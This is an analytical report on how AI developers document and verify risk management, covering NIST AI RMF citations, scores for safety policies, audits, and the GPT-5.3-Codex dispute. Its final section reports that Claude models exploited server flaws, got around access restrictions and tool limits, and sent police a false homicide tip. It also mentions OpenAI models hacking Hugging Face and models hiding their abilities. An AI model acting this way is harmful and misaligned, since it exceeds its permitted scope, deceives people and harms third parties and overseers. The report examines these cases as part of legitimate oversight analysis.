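The OECD (2026) launched version 2.0 of the questionnaire on 28 May 2026. The new version separates model developers, application developers and deployers (organisations that put AI systems to use), so each can focus on relevant questions, and it adds questions on AI agents. It also replaces many free-text answers with tick-boxes. The first version's flexibility had made answers hard to compare, according to a study of the first reporting cycle by Brookings, a Washington think tank.

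The OECD's new form, the *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, makes it much easier to cite the NIST AI RMF. The first question offers alignment with external frameworks as one possible answer and gives NIST's as the first example. In a later question, organisations say whether they contribute to standards for assessing risk, use them, or both, and tick standards from a list that includes the NIST AI RMF.

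The tick-box does not distinguish between contributing to a particular standard and using it. Suppose Larkfield AI, the invented developer, sent NIST comments on a draft in 2022 and has never applied the framework, but uses ISO/IEC 42001. It could truthfully answer "contributes and uses" and tick both boxes, and a reader might conclude that Larkfield follows the NIST AI RMF.

Companies answering the first version had to name the framework unprompted, whereas the new form lists it as an option. If more companies name the framework in their 2026 answers, much of the increase may be due to the new format. However, an unchecked box is more informative than a free-text answer that doesn't mention the framework, because the company has at least seen the option.

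Other questions in version 2.0 could produce better evidence. One asks who has the authority to deploy a model or system, what evidence and criteria they need, who must approve the decision and which safeguards must be in place. A full answer would cover far more than Manage 1.1 requires a company to decide, let alone publish. But companies answer in free text, so they can still be vague.

Another question is how the organisation sets thresholds for unreasonable risk. A footnote refers to the NIST AI RMF in connection with thresholds based on the severity of harm. Under the framework's Core, each organisation sets its own risk tolerance, so a company that answered "we follow NIST" would not have disclosed a threshold.

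### Help for customers who apply the framework

Developers also write for businesses that build on their models and may want to apply the NIST AI RMF themselves. A hospital that applies the framework to a chatbot on its website has to describe the chatbot's purpose and limits under Map and test it under Measure, and it needs information from the developer to do either well. A document that supplies this information helps the hospital follow the framework, whether or not the developer followed it when building the model.

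Microsoft's answers to the OECD describe several resources of this kind. The company has published 40 Transparency Notes since 2019, each covering the capabilities, limitations and intended uses of a cloud AI service. Customers of Azure AI Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, can also simulate attacks on their own systems (red-teaming) and produce reports that track whether their fixes work. The hospital could use a Transparency Note as a starting point for Map 1.1 and a red-teaming report as evidence under Measure. In its 2025 annual report, Microsoft itself used NIST's terms to group its customer tools into mapping, measuring and managing.

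OpenAI gives customers comparable information in its system cards, which describe a model's capabilities, limitations and safety test results. Its usage policies also require developers who build on its platform to ensure that automated systems such as chatbots tell people they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. OpenAI presents these as its own documents and rules, so a customer who wanted to use them for a NIST assessment would have to match them to the framework's subcategories.

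Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services, publishes AI service cards, which serve much the same purpose as Microsoft's Transparency Notes. Each card describes the intended uses and limitations of one service. A bank that uses an Amazon service to read scanned documents could copy this information into its own Map records, but it would still have to decide whether the service suited its customers and how many errors it could accept. The cards are evidence of how Amazon informs buyers about its products, but not of how it decides whether its most capable models are safe to release, which its separate Frontier Model Safety Framework covers.

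The same distinction applies to Google. Google Cloud still recommends the NIST AI RMF to customers, but Google's latest annual report does not mention it. Someone who read only the cloud documentation could easily conclude that Google organises its own AI governance around the framework.

### What buyers ask for

Some buyers ask suppliers about the NIST AI RMF directly. The City of San José, California, has a form for AI tools on which it asks suppliers to "list data protection frameworks you comply with", giving the NIST AI RMF and NIST's SP 800-53 as examples. It asks for certifications such as SOC 2 in the same box.

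The form treats the AI RMF as something a supplier can comply with, although NIST does not define what compliance would mean. The form also classes the AI RMF as a data protection framework, although privacy is only one of its subjects. If Larkfield wanted to sell the city a translation tool, it could enter "SOC 2 Type II, NIST AI RMF". City staff could ask for the SOC 2 audit report, but for the NIST entry they would have to take Larkfield's word or request evidence of particular practices.

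Other questions on San José's form are harder to answer by naming a framework. They cover how the tool is monitored for problems such as false positives and hallucinations (false statements presented as fact), how bias is managed, and whether a person can override the output. To answer the last one well, Larkfield might have to add an override button. A buyer can therefore get a product changed by asking about a specific feature, whereas a question about frameworks may lead the vendor to change only its sales documents.

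One city's form does not show how common such requests are, or whether San José has ever rejected a supplier over its answer. But developers appear to expect business customers to care about how they manage AI risk. In 2023 Microsoft promised customers an attestation on the NIST AI RMF. The OECD found that companies selling to other businesses use their questionnaire answers to inform clients and partners. In the OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*, the software company Salesforce openly argues that transparency is good for business.

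Contracts can also contain unpublished information. Smaller developers tend to share risk information directly in client contracts, according to MLex's *Larger AI developers have more advanced risk assessments, OECD says* (2025). A contract could require a supplier to follow particular NIST subcategories even if the supplier's public documents only mentioned the framework, and the customer could then enforce those terms.

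A company probably has a commercial reason to answer confidently when customers ask on a form which frameworks it "complies with", and a legal reason to be vague where the law penalises broken promises. The same company could reasonably tell a buyer that it complies with the NIST AI RMF and tell a regulator that the framework informed its approach, without changing how it manages risk.

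## Measuring company documents against risk management standards

A company's claim to comply with the NIST AI RMF reveals little about its rules, but outsiders can grade the rules it publishes. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frontier safety policies of twelve developers for SaferAI, a risk management nonprofit. A panel of experts graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Both assessments found vague thresholds and little independent oversight. Neither graded companies on their use of the NIST framework, so readers can use the results to check separately whether the companies that cite it most strongly also have the best rules.

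### A release decision in five companies' documents

Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI could all claim to meet Manage 1.1, which calls for a decision on whether to proceed with a system, because somebody at each company must decide to release its models. The companies differ in who decides, what evidence and threshold they use, who can object, and what they publish.

The answers below come from the companies' frontier safety policies, mostly through quotations and summaries in the two studies. OpenAI's policy dates from April 2025, xAI's from August 2025, and Google's and Anthropic's from April 2026. For Microsoft, the answers come from the version that Stelling and colleagues scored.

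| Company | Who decides | Evidence | Threshold | Who can object | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Senior executives with delegated authority | Capability tests, repeated with safeguards in place | Capability levels, mostly in words | Staff, through anonymous channels; no group with the task of challenging decisions | Each model's capabilities, limits, relevant tests and risk rating |
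| Google | An "appropriate governance function" | Early warning tests, plus a safety case if a model reaches a critical level | Capability levels in words; remaining risk must be acceptable | No officer or committee named | No promise to publish test results in version 3.0 of the policy |
| OpenAI | The company's leadership | A report on capabilities and another on safeguards | "High" and "Critical" levels, mostly in words | An internal advisory group and a board committee | For major releases, the tests and the reasons for the decision |
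| Anthropic | The chief executive, with the Responsible Scaling Officer | Risk Reports, every three to six months | Four capability levels, one of them partly numerical | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, in some cases | Risk Reports, with some passages removed |
| xAI | Not stated | Benchmark results | Numerical limits, which the benefits of a release may outweigh | No committee named; staff may alert government agencies | Safety publications; fuller versions for outsiders at xAI's discretion |

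At Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, executives normally make the decision. Google DeepMind's policy used to be more specific. Version 2.0 named three councils, but Stelling and colleagues point out that version 3.0 replaced them with the "appropriate governance function". Version 3.1 keeps that phrase. Google's annual report of February 2026 names the body, the Launch Review forum, but the safety policy does not.

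Most of the thresholds are hard to measure. Google's critical levels indicate a risk of severe harm, but Google does not specify how much harm is severe. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars, but does not state what probability of such harm it would accept.

OpenAI and Anthropic are more precise about AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI's critical threshold is met when a generation's worth of improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in effect since 8 July 2026, sets two alternative conditions. Either the company's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five), or AI progress has become twice as fast as before, plausibly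 because of automation.

Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one. If more computing power and better algorithms together brought a ninefold gain in a normal year, a year at double the pace would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Researchers can at least compare a rate of progress with an earlier rate. It is harder to put a number on "significant help" to someone who wants to build a biological weapon, which may be why companies describe those thresholds in words.

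Reaching a threshold does not necessarily stop a release. Anthropic recommends stricter measures for the whole industry than it plans to take itself, and says it cannot commit to them unilaterally. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards in response to risks from other companies' models, as long as it acknowledges the change publicly, does not increase the overall risk of severe harm, and remains more protective than the other companies.

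Both companies therefore leave room to consider marginal risk. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the AI governance research centre GovAI, defines marginal risk as the difference in risk from some baseline, as opposed to absolute risk, which is the total. A release may carry little marginal risk if competitors already offer equally dangerous models, even when the absolute risk is high. Map 1.5 of the NIST AI RMF would allow either measure.

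Of the five companies, only OpenAI clearly gives a body above management the power to reverse a release decision. Its Safety Advisory Group advises leadership on whether safeguards are sufficient. Leadership can reject that advice, but a board committee can reverse leadership's decision. At Anthropic, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a governing body outside the board, must approve a decision that depends heavily on marginal risk. In other cases they receive the decision and the supporting report, and the Future of Life Institute found it unclear whether they could veto the decision. Anthropic says that since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to request outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers.

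In its Risk Reports, Anthropic must explain whether it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks, which is more than Manage 1.1 requires. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the reports as valuable for transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. Microsoft's annual reports add a "Release" step to the NIST functions, but mostly give totals and selected examples rather than a record of each decision.

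xAI has published two newer versions since the one in the table. The latest, from June 2026, contains no numerical limits but has a firmer rule on when to proceed.

### How SaferAI built its criteria

Stelling and colleagues studied the twelve companies that had promised at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit to publish a safety policy and had done so. They read only these policies, not model cards or research papers, so that companies that publish a great deal would not have an advantage. They scored each policy on 65 criteria and gave a quotation, an explanation and a suggested improvement for each score. SaferAI had released an earlier round of ratings, also on 65 criteria, in July 2025, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025).

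The criteria come from a 2025 risk management framework by Campos and colleagues, which adapts practices from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and banking. Three of its authors also helped apply the criteria in the SaferAI study. The study cites the NIST AI RMF only as background.

SaferAI divides its criteria into risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. These resemble the NIST functions but are stricter. To score well on risk tolerance, for example, a company has to publish the maximum risk it will accept, ideally as a probability and an amount of harm. The study's example is a less than 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in economic damage. Under NIST's Map 1.5, a company can define its tolerance much more loosely and keep it in an internal file.

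Each criterion receives one of seven scores: 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100%. A score of 50% means the company gives decent information but leaves important gaps. A firm promise such as "we will" scores higher than a discretionary one such as "we may consider". One researcher scored the governance criteria, another scored the rest, and two more then checked the results for consistency.

Each of the four dimensions counts for a quarter of the total, and the authors weighted the criteria within each by how important they judged them to be. The decision-making group, for example, has four equally weighted criteria. Microsoft received 75% for naming the people responsible for risks, 0% for a management risk committee, 75% for its protocol for deciding whether to proceed and 0% for procedures after an incident, for an average of about 38%.

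The criterion closest to Manage 1.1 is the protocol for deciding whether to proceed. It makes up a quarter of the decision-making score, which is a quarter of governance, and governance is a quarter of the total. The protocol therefore contributes only about 1.6% of a company's total score, so a company could improve it considerably and barely move in the rankings.

### Scores and main gaps

| Company | Governance | Treatment | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Total |
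|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 7% | 13% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 11% | 16% | 18% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% | 16% |
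| Magic | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% | 8% |
| Median | 20% | 21% | 16% | 17% | 18% |
| Best answers combined | 75% | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% |

The last row shows the "peer ceiling", which is Stelling and colleagues' term for the score a company would get if it adopted the best answer any of the twelve gave on each criterion. It is three times the median score, so most companies could improve a great deal by copying promises others have already made.

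Companies did relatively well on the criterion closest to Manage 1.1. Ten of the twelve scored at least 50% for their protocols for deciding whether to proceed, and the other two, xAI and Cohere, scored 10%. Amazon stood out on security, with 74%, because it spends nearly three pages on specific measures such as encryption standards. But a detailed decision procedure is of limited use if the company has not defined the risk it is deciding about, and all twelve scored below 25% on risk tolerance.

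The paper describes risk analysis and evaluation as the weakest area because even the best answers combined reach only 39%, although the median is slightly lower for risk identification. No company expresses its risk tolerance as a combination of probability and severity, or commits to a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a limit on how often attackers get past them.

Risk identification is weak mainly because companies concentrate on a fixed list of dangers. Nine of the twelve scored zero on searching for unknown kinds of risk before release, and the others scored no more than 10%. Safeguards against losing control of a model also scored low, with a median of 6%. Companies tend to describe research they plan to do, which may be honest given the state of the science but does not show that they are prepared.

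In governance, the median score for having an executive risk officer is zero. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit, and Microsoft scored highest at 50%. None of the twelve companies promises to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

The study also found that some promises had become weaker. In version 2.0 of its policy, Google DeepMind gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example of AI substantially accelerating AI research. Version 3.0 referred only to "historical rates". Between February and August 2025, xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several places. Stelling and colleagues found no clear explanations for these changes, though the companies may have had good reasons.

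### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The winter edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found similar gaps. It covered eight companies and came out on 2 December 2025 (Cumming, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, 2025). Its reviewers wrote that companies still lacked transparent threat modelling, measurable thresholds, clear triggers for safeguards and independent oversight. These gaps roughly match the index's four indicators on safety policies, which are risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and risk governance.

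The July 2026 edition covers nine companies and evidence up to 3 June. Seven experts took part in the grading, and each decided how much weight to give the indicators within a subject. Anthropic received a B− for its safety policies, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C− and xAI a D. The other four companies had not published a policy and received a D− or an F.

On risk identification, the reviewers praised Meta's threat modelling but considered its treatment of chemical and biological risks inadequate. Meta's risk analysis is also uneven, because the company uses test scores to classify some cyber risks but discloses no specific thresholds for chemical and biological risks.

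Google received credit on risk treatment for linking its capability levels to RAND's security levels. For instance, a model that could automate AI research requires a higher security level than one that could substantially help with a cyberattack. xAI, by contrast, listed safeguards such as safety training and filters but did not specify which result would trigger them.

On governance, the Future of Life Institute found no audit function in the policies of Google, Meta or xAI. OpenAI's policy provides for independent security audits. Anthropic plans to commission an outside review about once a year, but the reviewer will check whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether the procedures reduced risk. The institute's reviewers also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening earlier promises to pause.

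The two studies broadly agree, but they are not independent. The Future of Life Institute took its indicators for safety policies from SaferAI and drew on SaferAI's evidence, although its own panel decided the grades. The index assessed xAI's August 2025 policy, though xAI had published a new one that December. It also assessed OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rather than the newer document with risk tiers that OpenAI wrote to comply with SB 53 and the EU Code.

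### Whether standards from other industries suit frontier AI

Nuclear power, aviation and finance may be poor models for frontier AI. Those industries developed their methods over decades, partly by learning from accidents, whereas nobody has comparable data on catastrophes caused by AI models. A company that published an exact probability of such a catastrophe might only give a false impression of precision. Anthropic makes a related point in its policy, saying it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a threshold has been passed.

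Stelling and colleagues accept part of this. They call their criteria aspirational, say low scores may be natural in such a young field, and acknowledge that good risk analysis may require methods that do not exist yet. But they argue that regulators, investors and the public may expect the same assurance from AI companies as from other dangerous industries, especially now that laws refer to these policies. They also argue that AI companies have reason to plan further ahead than other industries, because some harms could be irreversible, abilities may appear suddenly, and a model might conceal what it can do during tests.

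They also reply that the peer ceiling shows stronger promises are possible. This argument is most convincing for governance, where the ceiling is 75% and a company doesn't need new science to appoint a risk officer or an internal auditor. For setting a risk tolerance, the ceiling is only 23%, so the companies' policies provide little evidence that anyone can yet meet the criteria.

Even the governance ceiling should be treated with some caution. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, received 90% for having a management risk committee, while the next best company received 25%. The study discloses that SaferAI had helped G42 write its policy. Excluding G42's score on that criterion alone would lower the governance ceiling by about four percentage points. Companies with less capable models may also find it easier to make ambitious promises, because they are less likely to have to act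 on them soon.

The percentages depend heavily on the standard used. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence earlier compared company policies with 42 practices from a British government list and found that no company met more than 82%. The best result in the SaferAI study was 34%. The two studies counted different things, so the lower figure does not mean that policies became worse. Comparing companies within one study is more informative than looking at how far any company is from 100%.

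### Citation strength and scores

If citing the NIST AI RMF were associated with better rules, companies with stronger citations would tend to score higher. The table lists the strongest citation each company makes when describing its own governance. It excludes Coalfire's assessment of Google Cloud, which covered only part of Google's business.

| Company | Strongest citation | Score from Stelling and colleagues | Policy grade from the Future of Life Institute |
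|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | None found | 34% | B− |
| OpenAI | Claimed alignment | 33% | C+ |
| Meta | None found | 21% | C− |
| Google | Structural use, in 2025 only | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | Structural use | 18% | Not graded |
| xAI | Claimed alignment | 16% | D |

There is no sign that companies with stronger NIST citations score higher. Among these six companies, twelve pairs differ in citation strength, and in nine of them the company with the weaker citation has the higher SaferAI score. If Google counts as having no citation, because it dropped the NIST functions in 2026, the same is true of eight out of eleven pairs. On the Future of Life Institute's grades, which cover five of the companies, it is true of five out of eight.

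Six companies are too few to conclude that citing NIST goes with worse rules. Assigning the six SaferAI scores to the companies at random would produce a result at least as lopsided as nine out of twelve, in either direction, a third of the time. One new document could also change the result, since Anthropic may cite NIST in its full compliance framework and Meta may do so in the later parts of its policy.

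A larger sample would not establish cause and effect. Anthropic and OpenAI may score well because they have worked on frontier safety policies for longer, or because their models attract more scrutiny. Microsoft uses the NIST functions in its general responsible AI programme, but SaferAI scored Microsoft's separate policy on severe risks. A company could also apply all 72 NIST subcategories internally and still score badly because it publishes few details.

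Google dropped the NIST functions from its annual report between two editions of the index, and its overall grade was a C both times. The grades show no sign that Google's practice changed along with its headings, but they are weak evidence because they cover far more than the annual report. xAI's overall grade fell from a D to an F after it added its sentence about NIST in December 2025. The sentence cannot have affected the grade for its safety policy, because the reviewers were reading the August version.

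The citations and the policy scores are also limited because both describe only what companies have written. Stelling and colleagues scored whether a policy includes a process, not how good the process is, so a company could earn credit for a threshold set too high to catch a dangerous model. The Future of Life Institute says it has to assume that companies' official reports are truthful. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns business readers that the grades do not certify how safely a particular model performs in use. Companies can also fail to keep written promises. xAI, for example, had committed to sharing evaluation results but released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card.

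## Outside checks of what companies say they do

Grades for policy texts don't show how developers actually work, so outsiders have tried to find out by assessing products, certifying management systems, searching for public evidence that companies did what they promised, and comparing a release with the developer's own rules. The security firm Coalfire used the NIST AI RMF itself as the standard for an assessment, but that covered only one Google cloud platform in late 2023. Some of the best evidence on whether a stated safeguard worked comes from failures that the companies disclosed themselves.

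### Coalfire's assessment of Vertex AI

Coalfire assessed Vertex AI, the Google Cloud platform on which customers build and run AI applications, against the NIST AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001. Google Cloud says it "invited" the firm to do so. Google presumably paid for the assessment, although neither company mentions a fee.

Pote, Shurbutt and colleagues (2024) write in *Coalfire Partners with Google Cloud to Assess AI Governance and Security Risks* that, for the NIST part of the assessment, Coalfire divided the framework's four functions into 72 objectives, the same number as its subcategories. Coalfire analysed each objective in terms of testing, evaluation, verification and validation across the life of an AI system. This breadth is a strength, because NIST would have let Google choose only the items that suited it.

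The ISO part was a practice run for a certification audit. Coalfire held interviews to evaluate how Google had implemented the standard's requirements and controls. In these practice audits, the firm reports gaps as major or minor "nonconformities" so that the client can fix the worst ones before the real audit.

Each company published a blog post about the results. According to Coalfire's post, Google had adapted its existing security processes to AI, for example by adding an "AI Harms Impact Analysis" to its risk assessments. Google also drew on specialists in security, privacy, ethics and other fields to govern its AI work, and used automated tests, human evaluation and red teaming to look for inaccurate or unfair outputs. These details suggest the assessors learned a fair amount about Google's process.

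Neither post gives the number of nonconformities, the scale Coalfire used to measure maturity, or a result for any of the 72 objectives. Google says the assessment provided "valuable insights" that helped it improve security, so Coalfire probably found weaknesses, but Google does not list them.

The "mature" rating is also hard to interpret. Coalfire's post contains no rating, and the word comes from the headline of Google's post. A Coalfire assessor quoted there says that Google's AI principles "provide a mature foundation for AI development", which is a much narrower judgement than a rating of Google Cloud's controls. The assessor also says the principles are more than a decade old, though Google published them in 2018. Coalfire may have given a formal rating in an unpublished report, but readers cannot tell what Google had to do to earn it.

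Coalfire's post contains mistakes about the framework too. It describes Manage as quantifying risks and Measure as preparing for them, which roughly reverses the two functions, and it labels the text of Govern 2.1 as Govern 3.2. The public has little besides the post to judge the assessment by, though these errors do not show that the assessment was careless. Coalfire also sells AI governance services, and its president used the post to praise "Google's leadership in the field of AI".

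The assessment is relevant to a bank deciding where to run its loan-screening system, though it gives little detail. It contains little information about how Google develops frontier models. Google DeepMind, which trains Gemini, has a separate policy on severe risks that Google first published in May 2024, after the assessment. Google had no published capability thresholds at the time of the assessment, so Coalfire could not have checked whether Google followed them.

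METR's later work on Anthropic came closer to frontier development. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses part of the company's August 2026 report on the risks of its own models. The reviewers call their work "relatively lightweight" and say they relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They also disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any passage. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback without altering its conclusions. The review is limited because METR checked Anthropic's account and not the underlying evidence, but METR tells readers much more about such limits than Coalfire and Google do.

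### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate verifies

Google Cloud announced an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate on 18 December 2024, about a year after Coalfire's trial assessment, and Anthropic announced one on 13 January 2025. Both certificates cover an "AI management system", which is the set of policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews an organisation uses to control its work on AI.

An auditor checks whether the organisation has such a system and uses it. Suppose Larkfield AI, the invented developer, requires two vice presidents to sign a risk assessment before each release. The auditor could ask for the assessments from recent releases and interview the people who signed them. A missing signature would be a nonconformity. But if both vice presidents had misread the test results and approved a dangerous model, the signed assessment would still meet the company's requirement.

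The certificate is credible partly because an accreditation body also checks the auditor. Anthropic (2025) names Schellman Compliance, accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board, as its certifier. NIST has no similar system of accredited auditors for its framework.

An ISO certificate is more useful in a sale than a reference to the NIST framework, because a purchasing department can check who issued the certificate and when it expires. Manfra (2024), in *Google Cloud's commitment to responsible AI is now ISO/IEC certified*, tells customers that the certificate can support "their own compliance efforts". A company that wants to show customers outside proof of good AI governance therefore has reason to offer the certificate, even if they asked about NIST.

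However, the certificate does not prove that the company follows the NIST framework. The standard behind the certificate and the NIST framework both cover subjects such as roles and risk assessment, but Coalfire assessed Google against each separately, using different methods.

The certificate also covers only the parts of the company within its stated scope. Neither announcement lists the products or teams covered, and Google's does not name the certifier. Google's 2025 annual report does name the certified products. A reader would have to consult Anthropic's certificate, available through its Trust Center, to find out whether it covers the training of new models.

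Even within that scope, ISO/IEC 42001 sets no capability threshold or maximum level of risk. The organisation chooses its own risk criteria, much as it does under Map 1.5. The announcements suggest more than the standard requires. Manfra writes that Google's customers can be further assured that its AI services "meet the industry standards for quality, safety, and ethical considerations", although the audit covers how Google manages those services. Anthropic's list of key elements includes "rigorous testing and monitoring to verify systems behave as intended", but an auditor can confirm that a company monitors its models without finding out how much the monitoring misses.

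### Public evidence on the White House commitments

A certifier sees internal records but publishes little about them. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) instead used only what companies had published. It covered all 16 companies that had signed the voluntary commitments of 2023, including Apple, which joined in July 2024. xAI did not sign them.

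The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, using wording from the commitments. For example, the commitment on protecting model weights became three indicators, which cover cybersecurity, detection of insider threats and limits on staff access. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its own public documents showed that it had done what it promised, and 0 if the researchers did not find enough evidence. They did not use leaks, journalism or outside analysis, and they stopped collecting evidence on 31 December 2024.

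Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to vague commitments, such as the promise to work on "protecting children".

| Company | Score | Indicators met, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 25 |
| Anthropic | 80% | 24 |
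| Google | 77% | 23 |
| Microsoft | 73% | 22 |
| Amazon | 67% | 20 |
| Meta | 67% | 20 |
| Nine others, including IBM, Nvidia and Salesforce | 37% to 53% | 11 to 16 |
| Apple | 13% | 4 |

The average was 53%. The top six companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum at the time. Companies that signed in the first round, in July 2023, averaged 69%, while those that signed in September averaged 45%. The first group had slightly longer to publish evidence, but both had more than 15 months. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the first group's businesses better.

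Scores varied even more between commitments. Companies averaged 92% on watermarking and tracing AI-generated content, but half of them made no audio or image models and so met most of those indicators without doing anything. The eight that did make such models still averaged 84%. Companies averaged 34% on rewarding outsiders who report vulnerabilities, and eight scored zero.

Protection of model weights had the lowest average score. The paper gives it as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but the company scores it describes fit the lower figure. Eleven companies scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, each meeting two of the three indicators. A company may have good reason not to describe how it guards its models, so a zero here is weak evidence of poor security. Except in the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish proof.

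The scores can also be too generous. Meta received credit for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Wang and colleagues chose to reward any constructive step that met a minimum standard, whatever else the company was doing.

All 16 companies earned the point for joining a forum to share information because they belonged to a consortium that NIST had set up through its AI Safety Institute. The next point required a forum that shares information about risks. Wang and colleagues could not tell whether consortium members did so there, so membership alone did not earn this point, and only seven companies received it.

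None of the 30 indicators covers use of the NIST AI RMF. Microsoft made its pledge to implement the framework in its own longer list of commitments, so its 73% score does not show whether it kept that promise. Wang and colleagues mention a 2023 assessment by Barrett, Newman and Nonnecke of companies in relation to the NIST AI RMF.

The study also cannot show whether the White House commitments changed what companies did. OpenAI might have tested its models just as thoroughly without signing. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report on each commitment after six months, partly to make such changes visible.

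### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. A watchdog group soon accused OpenAI of breaking California law, in a complaint that concerned one of the company's own rules.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for extra safeguards when a model reaches the "High" level in cybersecurity. OpenAI wrote in the model's system card that this was the first launch it was treating as High in cybersecurity. It had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold, but treated it as High as a precaution because it could not rule this out.

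Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported the Midas Project's allegation. The group argued that the High level should also have triggered safeguards against misalignment, such as a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

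OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied with the law. It read the framework as requiring the misalignment safeguards only when High cyber capability comes "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the system card. Its tests and internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had found no such autonomy in the model. But the company also said it had no definitive way to measure it and relied on substitute tests.

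Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode replied that the wording did not look ambiguous. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release.

The argument about timing is persuasive whichever reading is right, because a company that interprets its own rule in the document announcing a release has an interest in the answer. OpenAI assumed High cyber capability because it couldn't rule it out, but it did not assume long-range autonomy, which it couldn't measure definitively. Its framework may allow this difference in treatment, but a reader might reasonably expect OpenAI to explain it.

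Before 2026, such a dispute would mainly have threatened OpenAI's reputation. Under SB 53, a large developer must follow the safety framework it publishes, so it could be penalized for breaking a commitment it originally made in a voluntary policy. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, described the law as asking companies to adopt "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

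The Midas Project could make its case because OpenAI's policy linked a specific capability level to specific safeguards. OpenAI's reference to the NIST AI RMF contains nothing that specific. Companies may respond to the dispute by writing clearer rules or, just as plausibly, vaguer ones.

The California Attorney General's office, which would have to bring any case, told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but could not confirm or deny any investigation. The February exchange therefore did not settle the legal question.

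In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, although it had lobbied against the bill a year earlier, according to Fortune (2026). The request came a month after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, but OpenAI disclosed it anyway. An expert told Fortune that tougher rules might also hinder OpenAI's competitors.

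### A false police tip as a test of monitoring

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed cases in which its Claude models took unintended actions on real websites. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four groups: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms, working around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and using link-shortening services to get around limits on a web tool.

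Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases had "minimal real-world impact", but readers can seldom check this because the company does not name the organisations, partly at their request. The exception is a case in Philadelphia, which the police there spoke about publicly.

Anthropic told Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a police page about an unsolved murder, the model filled in the tip form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reported that the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, though the website gave no description. Anthropic's instructions prohibited purchases, logins, new accounts, the entry of personal data and destructive submissions, but they "did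 not rule out form submissions".

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 July | Claude Haiku 4.5 submits the false tip |
| 31 August | Anthropic describes new monitoring of its evaluations |
| 9 September | Anthropic reports the results of a scan of about 481 million transcripts |
| 28 September | Anthropic finds the tip in its logs |
| 7 October | Anthropic tells the Philadelphia police |
| 9 October | Anthropic publishes its report |

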